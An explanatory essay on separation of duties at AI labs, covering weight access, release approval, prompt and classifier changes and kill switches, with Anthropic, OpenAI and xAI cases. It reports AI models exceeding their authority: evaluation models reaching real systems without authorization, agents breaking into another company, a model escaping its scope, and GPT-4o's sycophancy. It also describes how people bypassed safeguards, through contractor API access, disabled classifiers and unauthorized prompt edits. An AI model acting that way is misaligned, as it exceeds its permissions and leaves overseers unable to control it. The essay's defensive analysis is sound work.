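The draft also has a two-person rule for "Red Zones", the hardened rooms that contain any system with network access to protected models. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. This guards against hardware tampering, which approval software would probably never detect. The rule is expensive to staff, though, because keeping two people in one room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, and a team of eight on 40-hour weeks can supply only 320.

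The draft's most useful idea may be its ban on interactive coding inside "Weight Enclaves", the isolated systems with direct access to protected weights. In an interactive session, an engineer chooses each command after seeing the result of the last. A colleague who approves the session can't know what those commands will be, and can only decide whether to trust the engineer. The draft requires all code to be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters an enclave, so reviewers can read exactly what will run.

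The ban would slow down research that needs the weights themselves, including fine-tuning and the study of a model's inner workings, because researchers would have to submit their code for testing and signing each time they changed it. For other work, Thiergart and colleagues would let staff and AI models experiment more freely on the wider network, in confined environments outside the enclaves.

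Even then, approving programs individually may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an attacker smuggles out data by combining operations that were each properly authorized. They say current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. A reviewer who sees one harmless program on Monday and another on Thursday would need to consider what the two could do together.

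### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard addresses a lower level of threat than SL5. The company promised to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It counted criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees among those attackers, but a footnote excluded some employees.

The footnote defines a basic insider as someone with no access, persistent or temporary, to systems that process the weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders, but put sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a foreign state outside the scope of ASL-3.

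Despite their names, these definitions depend on access rather than skill. A brilliant hacker in the marketing department is a basic insider, while anyone allowed to request the weights through the two-party procedure is a sophisticated insider, however careless. The procedure surely makes theft harder for sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic did not claim that it made the company highly protected against them. The benefit Anthropic stated concerns compromised accounts.

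According to its record of changes, Anthropic added the exclusion by amending the footnote on 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". When it announced the new safeguards, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

The new wording led to a public dispute about cloud providers. A critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The company had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, yet it ran its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own interests in AI. The critic argued that if an executive at one of them ordered the theft, a team could gain physical access to the machines and, if competent, extract the weights. The critic thought an attempt unlikely but pointed out that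 the policy made no exception for attackers who were unlikely to try.

Anthropic's staff mainly replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment, and that the amended footnote put this scenario out of scope because people at a cloud provider could count as insiders. Another participant argued that well-built cloud systems prevent the provider's staff from reading a customer's data, even if they have physical access to the building, and that an outside security firm had confirmed this for Amazon's system.

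The critic answered that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own workers, and that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of defeating its protections. An Anthropic employee then said he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and did not know why the footnote was worded differently. His reading weakened the company's defence, because most data-centre staff have no such authorization and so the exclusion would not cover them. The employee thought these staff would find the weights quite difficult to steal, but he was not certain.

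The critic seems to be right about the wording. The policy attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", and few readers would expect that phrase to include a technician at Amazon. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on how well the cloud machines resist someone who can open them up, and the two sides did not settle that. Anthropic's two-party procedure doesn't help much, because a cloud provider's technician would not go through it. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access to model deployments. But the partner enforces those controls, and in this scenario its own executives are trying to get past them.

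### What changed in 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, although the details may change. It also recommends measures for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

Those recommendations do cover sophisticated insiders. Once AI systems can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. Its controls would probably have to restrict everyone up to the chief executive, and its security should roughly meet RAND's SL4. So Anthropic now says that controls will eventually have to cover the people it excluded in 2025, but it does not unconditionally promise to cover them.

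Anthropic has also started to publish Risk Reports, which assess its security controls as well as its models. It expects to issue them every three to six months.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. The reduction was part of a security drive that began in early April, after Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company did not give the number of accounts before or after. Some accounts evidently still had standing access in spring 2026, nearly three years after Anthropic proposed that nobody should have standing access to critical production systems. This does not necessarily contradict its 2025 description of two-party control, because an account may be able to enter a system without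 being able to read the weights stored there.

The reduction covered automated accounts as well as human ones. A two-person rule is hard to apply to automated accounts because a server may have to load the weights whenever it restarts, even at night, and getting two people to approve each restart is impractical. A company can instead require two people to approve any change to the program that loads the weights. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which would limit where a compromised program could send a copy of the weights.

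Someone who only wants to use a model can try to bypass these controls without touching the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Because nobody had taken any weights, closing the flaw was enough to end the contractors' access.

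## Who may release a model

A rule that two people must approve a copy of the weights leaves open who may release a model to users. After the release engineer at the eight-person company copies a new version onto the servers, somebody has to decide that users should get it, and somebody has to direct their messages to it. These are usually different people. A chief executive can decide on a release without knowing which commands to type, and the release engineer who knows them has no authority to decide.

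A company has to divide both the power to approve a release and the power to carry it out, each among more than one person. If three executives must agree on every release but the release engineer can still push any file she likes, their agreement restrains her only as long as she respects it. Two engineers who must push a release together are still carrying out one person's decision if a single executive can order both of them to do it. Even a well-meaning executive could order a release to meet a promised launch date before anyone has finished reading the test report.

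### From candidate to rollback

A release has roughly six steps, which a team of eight could assign like this:

| Step | What happens | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Someone nominates a trained model and freezes the file | Training engineer |
| Evaluation | Someone tests the frozen file | Safeguards engineer |
| Signed record | A build service records what went into the file and signs the record | Tools engineer, who maintains the service |
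| Approval | Two people agree to release the tested file | Product lead and safeguards engineer |
| Staged rollout | A small share of users get the new version, then more | Release engineer |
| Rollback | The previous approved version returns | Whoever is on call, alone |

The training engineer shouldn't run the safety tests, because she has spent weeks on the model and may be tempted to excuse a bad result. The safeguards engineer runs them, using pass marks that the team agreed on before anyone saw the results. She also gives one of the two approvals, and the product lead gives the other. The second approval protects the company if the safeguards engineer is dishonest, but less so if she is mistaken, because the product lead will mostly rely on her report. A larger company could find a second approver who understands the tests but didn't run them.

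No one may have permission both to approve a model and to roll it out. Someone who can do both can skip the tests, ignore the record and release whatever she wants. Whoever maintains the software that checks for approvals counts as an approver for this purpose, so the tools engineer, who cannot push a release, has taken over maintenance of the release pipeline from the release engineer.

Staging the rollout limits how many people a bad release reaches. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 20,000, and the first stage covers 100,000 conversations. The fault will appear five times on average, and the chance that it never appears is under 1 per cent. But somebody still has to recognize it in the logs, which is difficult if users like what the model is doing.

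To roll back a release, the company needs the earlier model and the prompt and classifiers that went with it. Even a quick rollback can't undo the effects of advice people have already taken.

### Signed builds and deployment checks

The servers can enforce these steps by using a fingerprint to recognize the approved file. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the entire file, and changing a single weight produces a different one. Each approver signs the fingerprint with a private key. Before loading a model, the servers recompute its fingerprint and use the matching public keys to check that both approvers signed that number. They refuse the file if either signature is missing or doesn't match, so a file that the release engineer swaps in after the approval won't load.

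The approvers also need to know where the file came from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, defines levels of assurance about a file's origin. The first build level requires a record of how the software was built. The second requires a hosted build service to create and sign that record. The third requires the service to keep its signing key inaccessible to the people whose code it builds, so that they can't forge a record for a file they made elsewhere.

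This kind of record is weaker evidence for a model than for ordinary software. An auditor who doubts a program's record can sometimes rebuild the program from the same source code and compare the results. Repeating the training of a large model could cost millions of dollars and would usually produce slightly different weights. The company therefore has to get the record right the first time. Even a perfect record shows only how the model was made, so tests are still needed to show how it behaves.

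Companies often compress a model before serving it to the public, which changes its fingerprint. The team then has to either test and sign the compressed file or exempt compression from the check. An exemption would save time, but it would let the release engineer alter the model after testing.

Google Cloud's Binary Authorization checks ordinary software packages before they run and can refuse any that lack the required signatures. Its emergency override, called "breakglass", lets someone deploy a package that fails the check and records that they did so. This is useful during an outage, but if the release engineer can use it alone, she can deploy anything, and the company depends on somebody reading the record soon afterwards.

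Anthropic reported in 2025 that it used SLSA to verify signatures in its build pipeline. It also required signed commits in the code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and signing it ties those changes to one person's key. Certain teams own the most critical parts of the code, and some changes need additional reviews.

These rules protect the checking software that the release steps rely on. If the tools engineer could edit the deployment check unnoticed, she could make it accept a model that the approvers had not signed. Mandatory signing of edits makes it harder for her to hide that she made the change, and required review lets a colleague reject it.

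Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up the re-review of minor updates to human-approved changes. This saves engineers from reading the same code twice, but a saboteur would probably target the re-review. As with prompts, the safest rule is that any edit after approval cancels the approval, at least for code that controls releases.

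### Who decides at the AI companies

None of these controls can establish whether a release should have been approved. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board can reverse that decision, but the advisory group cannot block a release that the leadership wants.

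The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In a separate document on legal compliance published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

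Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic gives the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officers then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, after approving the report.

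That order changes in one situation. The company may argue that its models add little danger because competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the role is "major". If the chief executive and the officer make that judgment, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

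Requiring two named officers to sign is better than requiring one, but the second signature could add little protection if that officer depends on the chief executive for his or her job. The policy's governance section doesn't address this, or what happens if the two officers disagree. It does separate decisions under the policy from changes to the policy. The two officers can propose changes, but the board has to approve them in consultation with the Trust.

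Other people can object to a release but cannot veto it. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The Trust can also demand an external review, a power that Anthropic added in April 2026, and the Trust must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports, but a significantly more capable model requires its own risk analysis. The officer's duties include approving "relevant" deployment decisions. The board and the Trust must approve Risk Reports, but it isn't clear that they must also approve a model released between reports.

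Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a safety case for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An appropriate governance body must find it adequate before the model is released. The framework doesn't specify which role makes this decision, so an outsider can't tell how independent it is of the people who made the argument.

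*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Most of the policies did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk officer in detail, scoring 75 per cent on that criterion. Three other companies mentioned a similar role, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

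The scores are based on published documents, and a company may have better procedures than it publishes. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Still, a company can easily drop an unwritten rule when a launch is late.

### Two releases at OpenAI

OpenAI's frameworks are about severe harm, but most releases are routine updates that don't raise that concern. In April 2025, one such update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

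That May, OpenAI published its own account of the decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated tests had looked good, and so had the A/B tests, in which the company gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and had not specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it.

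OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the favourable numbers or the testers' unease. It trusted the numbers and finished the rollout on 25 April. By that Sunday, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a rollback that took about 24 hours. It later called the decision to launch a mistake.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. Many people enjoy flattery, so a model that flatters them can do well in a comparison based on users' reactions. A larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The testers had an independent view of the model but no power to delay its release.

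OpenAI changed its approval process in response. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and would treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block one. It also committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals, even when the A/B results looked good. This gave the testers' qualitative evidence more weight, but OpenAI didn't say which role would assess it, so the testers may still have to persuade the same people who want to launch.

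In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its most capable public model. Internal tests had found that the new model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The cases differ too much to credit the new approval process. A model that exceeds its authority is a more obvious danger than one with an irritating tone, and OpenAI's tests had apparently measured the problem directly. OpenAI was also under much closer scrutiny by then, after its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. A better test of the 2025 reforms would be a popular, profitable update that passes every measurement but worries a few testers.

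### Release inside the company

A company's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, often long before a public launch requires a formal decision. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Even then, it gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

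Internal use involves fewer people than public release, but each can do more damage. Staff may have access to training systems, source code or weights, and may connect the model to these. Some also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. Outside testers and the public, who might notice a problem, have no access to the model.

Anthropic's policies don't identify who approved the internal use of Mythos Preview. It is also unclear which version applied, because version 3.0 also took effect on 24 February and a decision made a day earlier would have fallen under version 2.2. Under the current version, the Responsible Scaling Officer would presumably be responsible for approval, but Anthropic doesn't specify which internal uses count as "relevant" deployment decisions.

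The current policy is clearer about what happens afterwards. If Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The determination may come well after staff begin using the model. Had the rule applied to Mythos Preview and Anthropic made the determination on the first day of internal use, the analysis would have been due on 26 March, twelve days before the announcement. If the determination had taken three weeks, the deadline would have fallen after the announcement.

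The next Risk Report must also explain how Anthropic made such decisions and whether they still look reasonable. This review is useful, but it happens after the decision, and the approver's duties remain undefined.

Other rules are no more specific about who may release a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to review their safeguards when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally", but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for those safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release, with its own alignment tests and monitoring. Google DeepMind's framework also covers large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

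At the eight-person company, the people who approve internal use would probably be among the model's first users. The training engineer and the release engineer both want help with their code. Such a group could decide in good faith to postpone the tests. The company could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring two approvals, one of them from somebody who won't use the model. It could also limit approval to listed users and purposes and set an end date, after which continued use would require a new decision.

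It should also keep an unreleased model out of its own approval process. If staff let the new model review code, it might review changes to the deployment check that decides whether it can be released. An older model or a person can do those reviews in the meantime.

### One person to stop, two to start

Starting a release should require two people, either of whom can stop it. A mistaken stop usually delays the launch by a few days, while a mistaken release may do harm that no rollback can repair. This difference justifies letting one sceptic outweigh several supporters, even though it seems unfair to whoever wants to launch.

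The number of reviewers needed to stop a release can make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that five people review each release, and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a real danger. If any one of them can stop the release, the chance of stopping a dangerous one is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. If a majority is needed, the chance falls to about 32 per cent.

The one-person rule would also stop about 23 per cent of safe releases, compared with 0.1 per cent under the majority rule. If one release in 20 is dangerous, the one-person rule would stop about three more dangerous releases per 100 than the majority rule, and delay about 21 more safe ones. It is the better rule if a dangerous release does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless delay.

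That condition is easy to meet for a powerful new model. It may be harder to meet for a small change to a chatbot's tone, where a company might reasonably limit the power to a few trained testers. But GPT-4o's update also looked like a small change, and a hold of several days would have hurt OpenAI less than the rollback did.

If only the person who stopped a release can lift the stop, one stubborn or malicious employee can block the release forever. It is better to let two other people lift it after writing down why they disagree. Under that rule, OpenAI's testers could still have been overruled, but only by two named people.

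Stopping also carries risks. The blocked release may fix a dangerous flaw in the current version, and switching a model off can hurt users who depend on it. The person on call should have the power to act alone only to restore the last approved version or switch the model off. Restoring any other version needs two approvals, because a "rollback" to a model with a known weakness amounts to a new release.

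OpenAI has built a similar asymmetry into its research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room*, introduced in November 2026, describes a central service that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. (OpenAI's public models have separate systems for this, according to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026).) A job can start only after it registers with the service and is linked to an approved safety case. The program that runs the model then checks with the service before answering each of the job's requests. A person or an automated monitor can have the job marked as stopped, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). The program then refuses the job's later requests.

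The check is outside the code that researchers write and run, so a researcher can't disable it by editing her own job. If Control Room fails, model output stops too. This is inconvenient for everyone with a job running, but it prevents anyone from escaping the control by crashing it. The restart is the remaining weak point, because a researcher who could register the stopped job again under the same safety case could undo a colleague's decision in minutes. Someone other than the researcher therefore has to approve the restart.

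## Who may change a model's instructions and safeguards

The release checks at the eight-person company identify a model by its fingerprint, which depends only on the weights. After a release, the prompt engineer can rewrite the system prompt and the safeguards engineer can switch off a classifier. These changes may make the model seem like a different one to users, but the servers will still report that they are running the approved model.

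Changes to settings also reach people faster than a new model does. Suppose the chatbot has 600,000 conversations an hour. A new model released to 1 per cent of users first would handle 6,000 conversations in its first hour, while a new prompt released to everyone at once would affect 100,000 within ten minutes. The company could roll out prompts in stages too, but an engineer may think that excessive for one added sentence.

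A company should therefore treat a change of settings as a privileged action, which ordinary accounts cannot perform and nobody can perform alone.

### Five settings and how to review them

The system prompt is the most obvious setting, but others matter as much. A classifier may score each message from 0 to 1 and block those above a threshold. If the safeguards engineer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, the classifier keeps running but blocks almost nothing. An exemption list lets chosen accounts skip the classifier. A routing rule determines which model answers a message, so a careless edit could send the public to a model the company had approved only for staff. A logging switch controls whether the system records what the classifiers flag.

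The team could divide these settings as follows:

| Setting | Who writes the change | Who approves it | How to check the live setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Prompt engineer | Product lead | Compare the instructions the model receives with the approved text |
| Classifier threshold | Safeguards engineer | Training engineer | Send a harmless test message that the classifier must block |
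| Exemption list | Safeguards engineer | Product lead | Match every exempt account to an approved request that hasn't expired |
| Routing rule | Release engineer | Product lead | Compare the model that answered with the one approved for that user |
| Logging switch | Log auditor | Training engineer | Raise an alarm if records stop arriving |

The company can enforce the table by storing each setting in a text file in a repository, which keeps every earlier version and the name of whoever changed it. Each file has named owners, and the repository blocks a change until an owner who didn't write the change approves it.

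Reviewing changes in the repository accomplishes little if an engineer can log in to a server and edit the running copy. The company should let only its publishing program write settings to the servers, and that program should accept only approved files. As with the release pipeline, anyone who can edit the program can get around the approval, so a second person must approve changes to it as well.

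The live check catches whatever gets past these rules. Someone who cannot edit the settings should run it, and in this team that is the log auditor. For the system prompt, the check has to cover all the instructions that reach the model. Other programs may add the date, the user's name or further instructions to the prompt after it is loaded from its file, so the file can match the approved version while the model follows a paragraph that nobody reviewed.

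The October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a related check, a prototype that runs on the company's production systems and verifies that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all the text that passes between its models and its internal systems, which has exposed one rare, harmless glitch. Verifying the weights would not by itself reveal an altered system prompt, because the same weights produce the answers under any prompt.

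Emergencies need a faster route, as when OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce its sycophancy. The rule for rollbacks also works for prompts. One person on call can restore the last approved text, but should need a colleague's approval to add anything new and untested, even if that means waking the colleague.

### NIST's rule for changes

NIST's general catalogue includes control CM-5, "Access Restrictions for Change", which requires an organization to define, document, approve and enforce restrictions on who can change a system, both physically and through software. An organization that documents a restriction without enforcing it fails the control, as the chatbot company would if its handbook required a colleague's approval but its software let the prompt engineer publish without it.

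An optional enhancement, CM-5(4), requires dual authorization for changes to components and information the organization selects. According to NIST's explanation, two qualified people should have the skill to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organization approved. This is stricter than AC-3(2), the rule for privileged commands, which has no skill requirement for approvers.

CM-5 is part of NIST's standard set of controls even for low-impact systems, but its dual-authorization enhancement is not in any of the standard sets. A company that adopts only NIST's recommended controls will restrict who can edit a prompt, but one authorized person may still be able to edit it alone. To require a second person, the company has to add the enhancement itself and include prompts, thresholds and exemption lists among the components it covers.

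### Two changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two failures of this kind within three months. In February 2025, users of its chatbot Grok noticed a new instruction in the system prompt. It told Grok to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The employee had thought it would help. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved.

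Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. That may explain why the employee didn't ask first, since new employees are the least likely to know unwritten rules. But if xAI had a rule against acting alone, its systems did not enforce it.

He also argued that "the system is working as it should", because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read. That openness helped outsiders find the instruction quickly, but Grok had already begun to follow it. The public was therefore reviewing a change that no one had approved and that was already in effect.

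The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone modified the prompt for the Grok bot that answers posts on X, Musk's social network. The bot then repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

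In a statement the next day, xAI called the modification unauthorized and said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". It also said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident". xAI did not name the person responsible, and Engadget noted that it did not explain what had happened to the staff involved.

By its own account, xAI had no effective approval step in February, and in May it had a review process that somebody bypassed. A company can fix the first problem by introducing a rule and making the software enforce it. To fix the second, it has to find and close the bypass, because adding another approver would not stop someone who can avoid the process.

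xAI also blamed the May change for a later answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported. Without the altered text, outsiders could not check whether one edit had caused both problems. The company would have needed a record of every live version of the prompt to show this.

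### What xAI promised

IT-Online listed three remedies from xAI's statement. The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to "ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review". It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

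Publishing the prompts makes later review easier and gives outsiders a history to compare with Grok's behaviour. But as February had already shown, readers can object to a change only once it is public. They also have to trust that the published file is the one in use, because the public copy will not show a change that an employee makes only to the live prompt.

The added checks are the most important of xAI's remedies because only they could stop a change before it reaches users. But xAI didn't describe the checks or reveal how someone had bypassed the old ones, so outsiders can't tell whether the new ones can be bypassed the same way.

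Monitoring around the clock makes sense for a change made at 3:15 in the morning. It can shorten an incident, provided the people on duty can restore the previous prompt themselves and don't have to find an engineer while the problem continues.

Less than two months later, on 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Adolf Hitler. In an apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the underlying language model. The update had brought outdated instructions back into use and was active for 16 hours.

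xAI had kept its promise to publish prompts. A few days before the episode, the public file had gained a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed that line during the episode. Readers could see both edits. But xAI's explanation placed the main fault in other code that fed instructions to the bot, and someone reading only the prompt file could easily have missed it.

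The promise about review is harder to judge. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorized, so an approver may have agreed to it without realizing what it would do. The new checks could then have worked as designed and still let the update through, because two people can approve a harmful change if neither tests what the model does with its complete instructions.

Sixteen hours is a poor result for xAI, which had promised a monitoring team on duty day and night. Even if the team was in place and needed time to find the cause, staff didn't need to know the cause to switch off a bot that was praising Hitler.

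### The classifiers that did not run

In the Grok cases, a change produced strange answers that users noticed within hours. A missing safeguard can stay hidden much longer, because most conversations look the same with or without it.

Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access through the platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

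The cause was a flag, a label that makes the software treat some traffic differently. Anthropic had meant it only for internal use, but the contractors' traffic carried it too. The flag switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have detected, so no reviewer received an alert. It is unclear from published commentary who applied the flag to the platforms, whether anyone approved it, or who eventually found the gap.

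Vendors had screened the contractors, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026, someone seeking help with a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

Afterwards, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and dangerous uses.

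This evidence is reassuring, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5. Staff read suspicious conversations and red-teaming exercises, so they could not tell how many harmful conversations the model had missed among the ordinary ones.

Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes that a would-be attacker gains much more from sustained help than from a single exchange. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the Risk Report, questioned that general assumption. Someone who is stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. The contractors also averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and a person could spread a long project over many short conversations.

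Although no misuse was detected, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security parts of the document, argued that an eleven-month failure that also disabled its own logging was serious whatever its outcome. The Next Web reported that Anthropic now thought it more likely to have other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about. Anthropic also raised its February assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from very low to low, because that assessment had left out the feedback platforms.

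This could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith, so a rule aimed only at saboteurs would not have covered it. Separation of duties could have helped by splitting the flag into separate controls for blocking and logging. At the eight-person company, the safeguards engineer would control blocking and the log auditor would control logging. If somebody exempted a group of users from blocking by mistake, the classifiers would keep recording what they found, and a reviewer would see dangerous requests from people who should not have been exempt.

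A label on the traffic is also weak evidence that someone is an employee. A safer system would check each user's account against an approved list and grant the exemption only to people on it. Contractors on a platform marked "internal use" would then get the normal safeguards.

The live checks in the table take little effort by comparison. A program could send a test message through every interface each day and raise an alarm if the classifier failed to block it. If Anthropic had run such a test on the feedback platforms in May 2025, it would presumably have found the problem within a day.

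An alarm for missing records might have worked too. Sonnet 5 later flagged 440 transcripts over about 48 weeks, or around nine a week, not counting those from Anthropic's own teams. The original classifiers would not have flagged exactly the same ones, and red-teaming tends to come in bursts, but a month with no flags on a platform where testers were trying to trigger them should have made someone suspicious.

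Anthropic was much more careful when it deliberately changed a classifier so that its Fable 5 model would refuse fewer harmless biology questions. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company rewrote the rules that define allowed and prohibited content and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier and verified that it still caught harmful requests. This review protects only the traffic that passes through the classifier, so exemptions from the classifier need at least as much scrutiny as its rules.

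### Who may use a model with reduced safeguards

Some people have good reasons to use a model without its usual safeguards. A security team may need it to write an attack to test a defence, and an evaluator cannot measure what a model can do if a classifier blocks the answers.

Anthropic serves these users and the public with the same weights, in what it calls "two configurations", Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers and is available to the public, while Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards and is open only to organizations invited through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software. An administrator who turned off Fable 5's classifiers for one customer would in effect give that customer something close to Mythos 5 without an invitation.

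Granting an exemption is therefore much like releasing a model to one user, and should have similar controls. At the eight-person company, the safeguards engineer could propose an exemption for a named person, with a purpose and an end date, and the product lead could approve it. Neither should be able to exempt a whole platform with a single entry. Anthropic's roadmap includes access controls for trusted users who are exempt from its classifiers, but the public version doesn't specify who grants the exemptions or how long they last.

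In the summer of 2026, models running without cyber safeguards for evaluations gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic then asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, which Anthropic also follows. Before each evaluation, the testers should verify the test environment's settings. During it, a monitor given the permitted scope should end any run that goes outside it and alert a person. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners who use Mythos 5.

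One item on the list is that testers should tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". In some of the incidents, the prompt included the second claim even though the model had internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it reached were real. Whoever approves a prompt should check its factual claims against the other settings, so they need to be able to see those settings.

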